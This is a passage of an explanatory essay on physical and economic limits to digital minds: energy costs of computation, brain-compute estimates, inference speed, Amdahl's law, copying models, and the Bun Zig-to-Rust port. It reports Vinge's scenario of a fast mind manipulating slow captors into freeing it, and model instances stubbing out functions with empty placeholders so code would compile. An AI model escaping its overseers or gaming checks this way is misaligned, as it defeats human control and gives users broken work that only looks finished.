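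Organisations deal with this by putting specialists together. A company that develops a vaccine employs biologists, statisticians, engineers and lawyers, and between them they know what one mind with peak ability in every field would know. But each of them sees only part of the problem. A biologist may choose an ingredient without knowing that it is almost impossible to manufacture in large quantities, and the engineers may not find out until months later. A single mind that knew both fields could rule the ingredient out at once.

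So even without qualitatively better thinking, such a mind would be vastly more capable than one person, though it might be only somewhat more capable than a well-run organisation.

Today's systems are far better than people at some things and worse at others. Slate Star Codex observed that self-driving cars had faster reflexes than human drivers but coped badly with ice or animals on the road. Standard tests can miss such weaknesses. Ord points out that an AI with perfect scores on a set of routine computer tasks might still be unable to keep learning on the job, or might need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

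## Energy, heat and the speed of thought

The physical limits on energy, heat and signal speed are the best candidates for limits that all minds share, but a mind could run vastly faster than a brain without reaching them.

### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases a bit, a single 0 or 1. The minimum is

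kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to about 3 × 10^−21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, which would pay for almost 7 × 10^21 erasures every second.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd of MIT explains where the heat comes from. At the microscopic level, the laws of physics never turn two different states into the same one. So when a computer resets a bit to 0 regardless of its value, the information about the old value isn't destroyed but moves into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, also loses information, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A NOT gate only swaps 0 and 1, so it loses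 no information and there is no minimum amount of heat it must release.

In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could carry out any computation using only reversible steps, which lose no information. Such a computer could in principle recover the energy it put into each step. But real computers make errors, and correcting them erases information, so Lloyd expects every real computer to give off some heat.

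### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Energy also limits how quickly a computer can switch from one state to another. According to quantum mechanics, a switch that takes time t needs an average energy of at least πħ/2t, where ħ is a constant of nature, about 10^−34 joule seconds. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ simple logical operations per second.

Lloyd applied this formula to an imaginary laptop that weighs one kilogram, fills one litre and uses all the energy in its mass. By E = mc², that energy is about 9 × 10^16 joules, enough for 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. The laptop's memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even if the laptop made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun.

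A kilogram of ordinary matter that stored a bit on each atomic nucleus would be less violent. Lloyd estimates that it could still perform about 10^40 operations per second, or 10^25 times the usual figure of 10^15 for the brain. Nobody knows how to build such a computer, and perhaps nobody ever will, but these laws won't be the reason if engineers get stuck close to the level of the brain.

Lloyd's formula limits the total number of operations, so a designer has to choose how to divide them. If a thousand parts share the energy equally, each runs at a thousandth of the speed one part could reach with all of it. Distant parts would also have to work almost independently, because each bit in the imaginary laptop could flip about ten billion times in the time light takes to cross the machine.

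This matters for a single train of thought, because signals travelling at a given speed take longer to cross a larger mind. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, so a signal takes about a thousandth of a second to travel 10 centimetres through a brain. Light in a glass fibre can cross a data centre one kilometre wide 200 times quicker, in five millionths of a second, but it takes about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the Earth. A mind spread over the whole planet could do an enormous amount of computing, but its most distant parts would exchange signals more slowly than the two halves of a brain do.

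### How much computing a brain does

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tried to estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to match the brain, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. He gives most weight to the one that starts from the brain's mechanisms. For example, suppose the brain has 100 trillion connections, as Wolfram estimates, that each connection passes on a signal once every two seconds, and that imitating the effect of one signal takes ten operations. The computer would then need 5 × 10^14 operations per second.

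These numbers are all uncertain, and a signal might have complicated effects that take far more than ten operations to imitate. Carlsmith finds estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second plausible. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. Landauer's principle suggests a limit not far above that. If every operation erased at least one bit, 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10^21 operations per second.

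NVIDIA's H100, a chip that many AI companies use, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, almost exactly Carlsmith's middle figure of 10^15. This doesn't make an H100 as capable as a person. Carlsmith stresses that a computer would also need enough memory, fast enough connections and software that may be very hard to create.

The chip also uses much more power. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI, has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s and a capacity of 1,246 megawatts for its computing hardware, or about 845 watts per H100 equivalent. If the brain's work is equivalent to 10^15 operations per second, it uses about 40 times less energy per operation than Colossus 2. If it is equivalent to 10^17, the brain uses about 4,000 times less, and if 10^13, about twice as much.

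### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

Dividing the brain's 20 watts by 10^15 operations per second gives 2 × 10^−14 joules per operation, almost seven million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. Yudkowsky similarly claimed in 2021 that the brain was about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Jacob Cannell, who also writes on LessWrong, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that this is badly wrong and that the brain is within a factor of about ten of the limit for a computer of its size.

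A switch that used only Landauer's minimum energy would give the wrong result half the time. Cannell calculates that using about five times that minimum lowers the error rate to 1 percent, and that very reliable switching takes about 50 times the minimum.

Cannell then argues that the brain's basic operation is much more complicated than flipping a bit. At a synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, the brain in effect multiplies the signal by the strength of the connection. It does this with moving charged particles, which are noisy, so a precise result requires averaging over many of them. He estimates that eight-bit precision takes about 100,000 particles.

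Wiring fills most of the brain, and sending signals along it takes energy. Cannell treats a wire as a chain of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that moving a bit across each tile takes roughly the minimum energy again. On this model, the brain needs about one watt just to move signals around. He puts its total power at 10 watts, which leaves little room for improvement.

A smaller brain would need less wiring, but it would also have less surface to lose heat through. Cannell calculates that a brain a tenth as wide, using the same power and with no active cooling, would reach about 1,180 kelvin, hot enough to melt aluminium.

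Cannell uses this to argue against a sudden takeoff. If brains were a million times less efficient than physics allows, hardware could keep improving for decades after AI reached human level, and the improvement could come much faster if AIs did the engineering. If brains are already close to the limit, engineers will have made most of the possible improvements by the time they match the brain.

### The replies to Cannell

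*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, accepts that a reliable bit needs a larger energy barrier but argues that a computer can recover nearly all of that energy and lose only Landauer's minimum. Multiplication doesn't require noisy particles, and the theoretical minimum energy for multiplying two eight-bit numbers digitally is almost 20,000 times lower than Cannell's figure for a synapse. Moving a bit also has no minimum energy requirement. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and a machine could recover the energy that set the drive moving when it slows down.

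Cannell answered in the comments that he had meant only conventional computers, which people know how to build and which waste the energy of each bit they discard. He pointed out that hardly anyone works on reversible computers and that they may never be practical at room temperature. He agreed that he should have stated this restriction more consistently. It makes his claim one about near-term engineering rather than about what physics allows.

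The argument about wires fared badly even on those terms. Cannell helped fund a prize for the best technical criticism, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, the organiser, reported the results in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. Steven Byrnes, one of the four winners, objected to modelling a wire as a chain of tiles. He argued that when a chip raises the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises along the whole wire at practically the same time. No part of the wire copies a bit from its neighbour, so no energy is needed for copying at each tile.

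Ege Erdil, another winner, suggested testing the model against a real cable, and a contestant did the calculation for a thick coaxial cable 100 metres long. If one watt goes in, 0.906 watts are lost as heat, but the remaining signal could in theory carry about 160 billion bits per second. That is less than 0.06 femtojoules (6 × 10^−17 joules) of heat per bit for each millimetre of cable. Cannell's supposed minimum was about 10 femtojoules, well over a hundred times as much. The wires in a chip waste 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit for each millimetre, but the contestant attributed this to engineering constraints. Gietelink Oldenziel had once given a talk in support of Cannell's view, but the debate made him much more sceptical of it.

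Someone could still accept Cannell's conclusion for conventional chips without accepting his model of wires. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how energy-efficient such chips can become by adding up the minimum energy needed to switch transistors, charge wires and make up for leaked current. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times better than the chips of the time. They warn that it could be wrong by a large factor, partly because nobody knows how many transistors the best possible design would need to switch per operation.

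If a 20-watt brain performs 10^15 operations per second, it performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, and the best conventional chip would be about 90 times more efficient. At 10^17 operations per second, the top of Carlsmith's range, the chip would only match the brain. So Cannell could be right about conventional hardware only if the brain does far more computing than Carlsmith thinks likely.

### The power of a data centre

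Even if Cannell is right that no computer can ever do more per watt than a brain, step 5 of the shared-limits argument doesn't follow, because a digital mind isn't limited to the 20 watts a brain uses. A brain gets its energy from food and has to lose its heat through a mobile body, while a data centre can have its own power station and cool its chips with water.

In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts, enough to power 47 million human brains. The newer figure of 1,246 megawatts would power about 62 million. The 99 AI data centres covered by Epoch AI total 15.7 gigawatts of capacity, about a tenth of what all eight billion human brains use. Epoch AI bases these estimates on satellite images, permits and similar evidence, and expects about 80 percent of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Data centres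 typically use an average of only 60 to 80 percent of their capacity.

If chips matched the efficiency of brains, Colossus 2 could do as much computing as 62 million people. At their present efficiency, it can do as much as about 1.5 million, assuming a brain performs 10^15 operations per second. Carlsmith's range of estimates for the brain puts the figure anywhere from 15,000 to 150 million. The number of digital minds Colossus 2 could run also depends on their software and memory. Still, even 15,000 brains' worth of computing in one machine would be surprising if equal limits produced equal minds.

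Thinking faster also takes more energy, but not a prohibitive amount. Cannell calculates that a machine that imitated the brain's design and worked at the limit of efficiency would need about 10 watts at the brain's speed and 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the faster machine would cost a dollar an hour to run, and each hour it would do as much thinking as a brain does in a thousand hours. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, but it would be within Cannell's own limit on efficiency.

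When a critic suggested that an AI could use more chips, Cannell objected that NVIDIA didn't yet make a million high-end chips a year, and that chipmakers would need time to increase production even tenfold. That was a reasonable objection to an intelligence explosion within days, but it has little bearing on the longer term. Colossus 2 alone now has the computing power of nearly one and a half million H100s.

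### Firing rates and clock rates

A neuron can fire at most about a thousand times per second. An H100 goes through 1.83 billion clock cycles per second, and in each cycle its circuits can take one small step. The ratio is about 1.8 million, and comparisons like this give people the idea that AIs could think a million times faster than humans.

But an H100 does much less in one clock cycle than a brain can do in the time a neuron takes to fire. All of the brain's 100 trillion or so connections can work at the same time, while an H100 performs only about 540,000 operations per cycle. At that rate, 10^15 operations take about 1.85 billion cycles, or just over one second. So if a second of human thought takes 10^15 operations, an H100 would think at about human speed, even though its clock is 1.8 million times faster than a neuron.

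More chips could make a model faster if they divided the work of each step. But they would have to exchange results before starting the next step, and at 1.83 billion cycles per second, light travels only 16 centimetres per cycle. A model that wrote 100 tokens per second on such chips would take 18 million cycles for each token. How much faster it could run depends on how many of those cycles designers can remove or run in parallel, which the clock rate doesn't determine.

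### Ten bits per second

People's output is surprisingly slow. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed a wide range of activities for their article *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) summarises the survey as finding that typing, movement, perception and memory tasks all proceed at roughly 10 bits per second.

The figure measures how much uncertainty about the outcome a person can remove each second. For example, a very fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter from the text so far, so each character carries only about one bit of new information, and the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Pressing a key a little harder doesn't count, because the text stays the same. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that someone typing through an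 advanced brain implant might eventually communicate about as fast as someone on the telephone.

People can think hard while producing little output. A chess player who chooses one of 32 legal moves supplies five bits. If the choice takes twenty minutes, the rate is about 0.004 bits per second, but the player may have been thinking hard the whole time. So Zheng and Meister's estimate is a good measure of how quickly people can express decisions, but not of how much computing their brains do.

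### The fastest models of 2026

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measures how fast AI services write. NVIDIA reports that Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model, reached a median of 3,431 tokens per second on NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX hardware. People speak at about 150 words per minute, or a little over three tokens per second, so the model writes about a thousand times faster than a person talks. At roughly four characters per token and one bit per character, it produces about 14,000 bits per second, compared with 10 for a human.

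Larger models are slower. According to Digital Today, Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens per second on hardware from the chipmaker Cerebras, about 300 times the speed of speech. That was 23 times as fast as the median service, which therefore produced about 43 tokens per second, or about 13 times the speed of speech.

A model that writes faster than a person does not necessarily think faster, because it may need more words to reach the same conclusion. Suppose a model writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a problem that takes an expert ten minutes. On hardware that generates 981 tokens per second, it finishes in about half a minute, some 20 times faster than the expert. The same model needs almost twelve minutes on hardware that generates 43 tokens per second, which makes it slower than the expert.

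In one test, Cerebras took 5.6 seconds to read a 10,000-token input and write a 500-token answer. At 981 tokens per second, writing the answer takes only about half a second, so the other five seconds or so must have gone on other work, such as processing the input.

### Why one fast instance costs more than many slow ones

To write a token, a model has to use a large part of the numbers it learned in training, which the chip must first fetch from memory. Fetching a 16-bit number takes more than 500 times as much energy as using it once in a calculation, based on rough figures from Ho and colleagues of 5 picojoules to fetch one bit from a chip's main memory and 0.15 picojoules for a whole 16-bit operation.

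An operator can share the work of reading parameters from memory by running many instances together. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters that take up 100 gigabytes, and the chip can read 5,000 gigabytes per second. Reading all the parameters once takes 20 milliseconds, so a single instance produces 50 tokens per second. Once the chip has fetched a parameter, it can use it for a hundred instances almost as easily as for one. A hundred instances would then produce 5,000 tokens per second in total, with about a hundredth as much data read per token.

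This doesn't make any of the instances faster. To speed one up, the operator can divide the parameters among ten chips, which read their shares at the same time in only 2 milliseconds. The chips also have to exchange results many times for each token, which might take another 2 milliseconds. The model would then write 250 tokens per second, five times as many as before, but on ten times as many chips. With a hundred chips, the reading would take 0.2 milliseconds, but the exchange would still take 2. The model would be about nine times as fast as on one chip, and each token would cost about eleven times as much.

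Another solution is to keep the parameters in the small, very fast memory next to a chip's arithmetic circuits. That memory holds far less than the main memory, so the operator needs many more chips to fit the same model. Cannell describes the same trade-off for brains. For a fixed amount of energy, a mind can have a large memory that it uses slowly or a small one that it uses fast, and he thinks brains evolved the large memory because it is better for learning. He thinks a 2021 graphics chip could do as much arithmetic as a brain but had less than a thousandth of the necessary memory. An operator who bought a thousand such chips to hold one artificial brain would have enough arithmetic capacity to run a thousand copies of it.

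Customers pay for speed too. Willison (2025) reported that Moonshot was selling a version of its Kimi K2 model that wrote 40 tokens per second, up from 10, at twice the usual price. That was a half-price launch offer, so the full price would have been four times the usual one. These prices fit the pattern, but a company's prices are only weak evidence of its costs.

Developers can avoid part of the extra cost with speculative decoding, in which a small model quickly drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. This works well when the text is predictable, as computer code often is. When the next step is hard to guess, the large model rejects most of the draft and goes back to generating tokens one at a time.

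### Amdahl's law

A mind that thinks a thousand times faster won't finish every job a thousand times sooner. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about machines with many processors, and it applies to any task that has a part nobody can speed up. If that part takes a share s of the original time and everything else becomes k times faster, the whole task becomes

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

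times faster.

Suppose an engineer spends 100 hours on a project, 90 of them thinking and 10 waiting for parts to arrive and tests to finish. A digital mind that thinks a thousand times faster needs 5.4 minutes for the thinking but still waits 10 hours. It finishes in just under 10.1 hours, about 9.9 times faster than the engineer. Even if its thinking took no time, it would finish only ten times faster.

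| Share of the task spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times faster overall | 91 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

The most promising defence of step 5 is that thinking is seldom the bottleneck, and Amdahl's law quantifies this defence. A very fast mind would finish hardly any sooner than a human in work that is mostly waiting, such as growing crops, but it could finish far sooner in programming or mathematics, where there may be almost nothing to wait for.

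The share can also change. Amdahl's law assumes that the fast mind does the task in the same way as the slow one, but a fast mind would have good reasons to work differently. At a thousand times human speed, a ten-minute test feels like a wait of almost a week. The mind could use that time to work out which tests it really needs, replace some of them with simulations or start on other projects. It could finish ten projects like the one in the example in little more than ten hours, as long as it could order parts and run tests for all of them at once. Each project would still be only 9.9 times faster, but the mind would get almost a hundred times as much done as the engineer.

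Some delays come from waiting for other people. A lawyer who waits three days for a colleague's comments would wait only minutes if the colleague were also a fast digital mind. Other delays, such as the time a bone takes to heal, would remain and would also limit how quickly a whole economy could grow.

### Vinge's dog

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge doubted that speed alone could produce the most important kind of superintelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he used "weak superhumanity" for what Bostrom later called a speed superintelligence. "Strong superhumanity" would be something more, though he found it hard to say what. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

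The expected answer is no, because a dog lacks the necessary concepts and has no way to build them. Vinge added that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. His example is a good objection to the view that enough speed can make up for any defect in a mind. It also counts against the idea that time is the only important difference between minds, an idea the shared-limits argument applies to humans and everything above them.

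Defenders of that argument can answer that humans, unlike dogs, are above the threshold of abstract reasoning. A thousand years of human thought, unlike a thousand years of dog thought, produced calculus and quantum theory. But this answer makes fast human-level minds look more powerful, because they would be above the threshold too. If such a mind needs only more time to reach any insight, then fitting a thousand years of thinking into one calendar year gives it an enormous advantage over slower minds.

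Vinge thought that humans could not control even a weakly superhuman mind. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only a narrow channel for communicating with captors who think a million times more slowly. If a captor takes an hour to consider a request, the prisoner has the equivalent of 114 years to prepare for the answer. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

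He also expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, three weeks would feel like more than 57,000 years. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), another version of the essay, he wrote that a mind whose capacity never grew would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. A mind only a thousand times faster than a human would reach that age in a few calendar years. In that time the outside world would supply only a few years' worth of new experiments, conversations and books, so the mind would have to come up with nearly everything else it thought about itself.

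## Copying a mind

A single instance of a digital mind can follow only one train of thought, however fast it thinks. Copying lets its owner run many at once, and it removes most of the time spent on education. A thousand surgeons who each train for twelve years spend 12,000 years learning in total, and the next thousand have to start from the beginning. But a trained model is a file, and one with 100 billion parameters at one byte each takes 80 seconds to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, after which the copy can do everything the original could.

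This applies only to what a model learned in training. If an instance of a current model spends a week working out how a company keeps its accounts, its parameters normally stay the same. Other instances learn nothing from it unless somebody saves its notes or the developer trains the model again. Notes are still an efficient way to teach, because one instance can write them once and every other instance can read them within seconds.

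### Sotala's list of advantages

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) sorts the ways a digital mind might outperform people into four groups. Hardware could give it higher serial speed and let it do more things in parallel. It could improve itself by changing its algorithms, adding new mental modules or altering its motivations. Digital minds could co-operate better because they can be copies of one another, communicate more easily and transfer skills. The last group is human handicaps, such as limited computing capacity, faulty rules of thumb and reasoning distorted by social motives.

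A commentary published by IEET, a technology ethics institute, cites the list as evidence for what it calls the Decisive Advantage Thesis, the claim that AIs could have significant and possibly decisive advantages over humans. Most of these advantages don't require qualitative superiority. New mental modules might produce such superiority, but a copy of a good chemist would have only the original chemist's understanding.

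Sotala concluded that the speed at which a digital mind could use its advantages depends heavily on how hardware grows and how easily engineers can modify minds. If the first human-level mind needs the world's largest computer, its owner can run only one copy until more chips are available, but if it fits on a common chip, the owner could have a million copies almost at once. If nobody can alter a mind without damaging it, every copy keeps the original's weaknesses. Transferring a single skill to a different mind is harder than copying a whole mind, because somebody has to find out how the first mind stores the skill and how to fit it into the second.

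### Hanson's economy of copies

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a world where engineers can scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer. He calls such a model an em, short for emulation, and expects ems within the next century or so. An em thinks like the person it models, so ems have the same kind of intelligence as humans, but most of them run much faster, and anyone with the hardware can make more.

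The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre where Hanson was an associate, gave the example of training one em for a job and copying it a million times. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams, so the members don't have to learn to work together. Most ems in his scenario are temporary copies that do one short task and are then deleted.

He expects wages to fall almost to subsistence. Suppose an em accountant costs one dollar an hour to run and earns twenty. Every extra copy makes a profit, so people keep making copies until competition pushes the wage down to little more than a dollar. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, most ems would earn just enough to pay for their energy and rent their hardware, and faster ems would have to pay more.

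Hanson argues that brains become less flexible with experience, so an em's mind would become fragile if it ran for long enough. He therefore doesn't think copying would make workers immortal. An employer could deal with this fragility by storing a copy of an em at its most productive age and starting each new task from that copy.

The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, but in Hanson's baseline the em economy doubles at least once a month. Two years of monthly doublings would make it nearly 17 million times its original size, which would take about 360 years at today's pace.

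If Hanson is right, steps 1 to 4 of the shared-limits argument can all be true while step 6 is false, since every em is a human mind. But his growth estimate also requires chips, power stations and factories to double every month, and extra copies of an engineer don't make concrete set faster. Nobody can emulate a human brain yet, so the scenario rests on economic theory rather than observation. The claim about wages is safer because it requires only that copies are good substitutes for workers, that hardware is cheap and that owners compete.

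Copying would also change how fast a population can grow. According to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom expect digital minds to greatly outnumber humans because people can create them far faster. Raising a human worker takes about two decades, while adding a digital worker takes only as long as getting another chip.

### How many instances one cluster could run

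For current AI systems, the number of copies can be estimated from two standard approximations. A language model with N parameters uses each one in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so writing a token takes about 2N operations. Training also requires calculating how to adjust each parameter, which adds about 4N operations per token, so training on D tokens takes about 6ND operations.

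Suppose a company trains a model on 3 × 10^13 tokens in 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. Its cluster, the group of connected chips that does the training, performs

6N × 3 × 10^13 / 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^7 × N

operations per second. Afterwards the company could use the same chips to run the model. Dividing by 2N gives 11.6 million tokens per second, enough for some 230,000 instances at 50 tokens per second each. Together they would write a trillion tokens a day, as much text in a month as the model saw in training.

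N cancels out, so the result is the same for a small model and a large one. The larger model needs more operations for each token, but it also needed a larger cluster to finish training in 90 days. The result does depend on the training time, because if the company had taken 180 days, it would have needed only half the chips and could run only half as many instances.

The actual number could be much lower. Chips spend more time waiting for data from memory when generating text than during training, and if they did a third as many useful operations per second, the cluster could run only 77,000 instances. Each instance also has to read documents and keep track of what it has written. As this text gets longer, it takes up more memory, and looking back through it requires operations that the 2N estimate leaves out. The company will also want many of the chips for serving customers and training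 the next model.

Other changes would raise the number of instances. Developers can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. A model with a tenth of the parameters could run in ten times as many instances, though usually with some loss of ability. Developers can also store each parameter less precisely, which lets chips fetch and use it faster. Agents, meaning instances that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a compiler, spend part of their time waiting for those tools, and the chips can serve other agents meanwhile.

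The number of workers a cluster can match depends on the problem as well as on how many instances it runs. In the earlier example, a model needs 30,000 tokens to solve a problem that an expert solves in ten minutes. An instance writing 50 tokens per second also takes ten minutes, so the cluster would match 230,000 experts on such problems. It would match none on problems the model can't solve, and most real jobs contain both kinds.

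### What more attempts can achieve

If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each instance of a model has an independent one percent chance of solving a problem, 100 instances have a 63 percent chance of solving it and 500 have a 99.3 percent chance. But a model also averages one percent if it always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others, and then 500 instances solve no more problems than one.

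Real models are somewhere between these extremes. In *Large Language Monkeys*, published in 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues tested repeated attempts on a set of real software faults. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent of them in a single attempt and 56 percent with 250 attempts at each. This is a large gain for an unchanged model. But if the model had had a 15.9 percent chance of fixing each fault on every attempt, 20 attempts would have fixed 97 percent of them.

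Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues explained this kind of slow improvement in 2025. The chance of failing at any one problem shrinks exponentially with more attempts, but problems with success rates very close to zero come to make up most of those still unsolved. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share of problems unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). Nine attempts leave 10 percent unsolved and 99 attempts leave 1 percent, so each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many attempts.

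Extra attempts also help only if someone can tell which one succeeded. Software tests can often do this, and so can proof checkers. Without such a check, the usual method is to choose the most common answer among the instances. Brown and colleagues found that, on mathematics problems, this method and scoring answers with another model both stopped improving much after a few hundred attempts, although more attempts kept producing correct answers that these methods failed to pick out.

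### Shared blind spots

Voting works well when people make different mistakes. If 101 voters are each right 60 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60 percent of the time. Instances of one model are closer to the second case, since they have the same parameters and differ only in their instructions, the text they have processed and the random sampling of their output.

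Even different models make similar mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, published in 2025. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If a question has three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so checking an answer with another company's model helps less than it might seem to.

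The cost of such correlation is easy to calculate for estimates, such as forecasts of next year's oil price. Suppose one instance's estimate has an average squared error of 1, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two instances. The average of n estimates then has a squared error of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

If ρ is 0.2, a thousand copies reduce the error to 0.2008. Five forecasters with independent errors would reduce it slightly more, to 0.2.

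People make correlated errors too, especially if they trained at the same schools and read the same journals. But scientists have led different lives, and some may notice what others miss because of an unusual hobby or a past failure. A company can imitate some of that variety by giving instances of a model different documents and roles, or by using several models.

Copies can also waste effort by duplicating each other's work. If 1,000 instances each pick one of 1,000 possible experiments at random, they will try only about 632 of them. Copies that share preferences will do worse, because many will choose the experiment that looks best to all of them. Assigning the experiments solves this but requires some coordination, and it doesn't help with steps that must be done in sequence.

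### Sixty-four instances and half a million lines

A large programming job in May 2026 shows how well copying can work. Bun is a widely used tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Its creator, Sumner, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). The work took 11 days and about 50 automated workflows. Up to four workflows ran at once, each with 16 instances of the model, for a peak of about 64 instances.

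Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide that all the instances of Claude used. One instance translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. Sumner tried this process on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, the instances wrote about 1,300 lines per minute.

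The instances soon interfered with each other's work. About two minutes into the full run, one instance set unfinished changes aside, another brought them back, and then a command discarded unsaved work. Giving every instance its own copy of the project would have filled the disk, so Sumner divided the instances among four copies and banned the commands that had caused the trouble. Later, a single slow search could freeze the disk for minutes.

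The instances also shared a misunderstanding. When Sumner asked them to get every part of the program to compile, they began replacing faulty functions with empty placeholders, which compile but do nothing. He changed the instructions for the reviewers, and a few hours later the problem had stopped. A mistake shared by many copies is dangerous, but one correction can reach all of them, whereas a manager might have to retrain 64 employees one by one.

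The reviewers were instances of the same model as the translators, but they saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught many bugs, including some that would have made the program use memory after releasing it. The finished port still had 19 known faults that the old version didn't have, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. That fits the idea of a shared blind spot, although human reviewers could easily have missed the same faults.

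Translation was the easiest part to divide. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, it took only about two days. But the translated program had about 16,000 compiler errors, and nobody could run it until they were fixed. Then the instances had to make it pass Bun's tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23, and it took another day and a half for all the tests to pass on Linux. More instances would have shortened some of these stages, but they couldn't have fixed a test failure before the program could run.

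Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Using the model cost about $165,000 at public prices, and one engineer supervised it for most of the 11 days. The comparison is his own, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells Claude. The job was also unusually well suited to many copies of a model, because the old program showed exactly what the new one should do and a test suite with more than a million checks already existed. Designing Bun in the first place would have been much harder to divide among 64 instances.

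The result works outside the tests. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on Bun. Bun wasn't the only case. Anthropic reports that individual developers there used Claude to migrate ten code packages in one month, each with tens or hundreds of thousands of lines.

Sumner's token counts also give a rough check on the figure of 230,000 instances. His instances wrote 690 million tokens, read 5.9 billion new ones, and reused stored results for 72 billion tokens they had already processed. If 64 instances worked throughout the 11 days, each wrote about 11 tokens per second and read almost 100 new ones. If reading a new token takes as many operations as writing one, the cluster in the example could run about 107,000 such instances. This leaves out the resources needed to reuse stored results,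 so the true number would be lower.

### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

The largest reported group of copies doing research is at Anthropic. In September 2026 the company published figures on its own use of AI in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. That is about an eighth of the theoretical 230,000, although it covers only one platform.

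The number of agents doesn't show how much useful work they do. Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26 percent of its AI research and development, meaning Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It found no area where Claude worked fully autonomously. These are the company's own ratings, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

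The Decoder reports that human code review is the new bottleneck at Anthropic. If a programmer can properly review 1,000 lines a day and a program writes 10,000, the backlog grows by nine days of review work every day, and running more copies of the program makes it grow faster.

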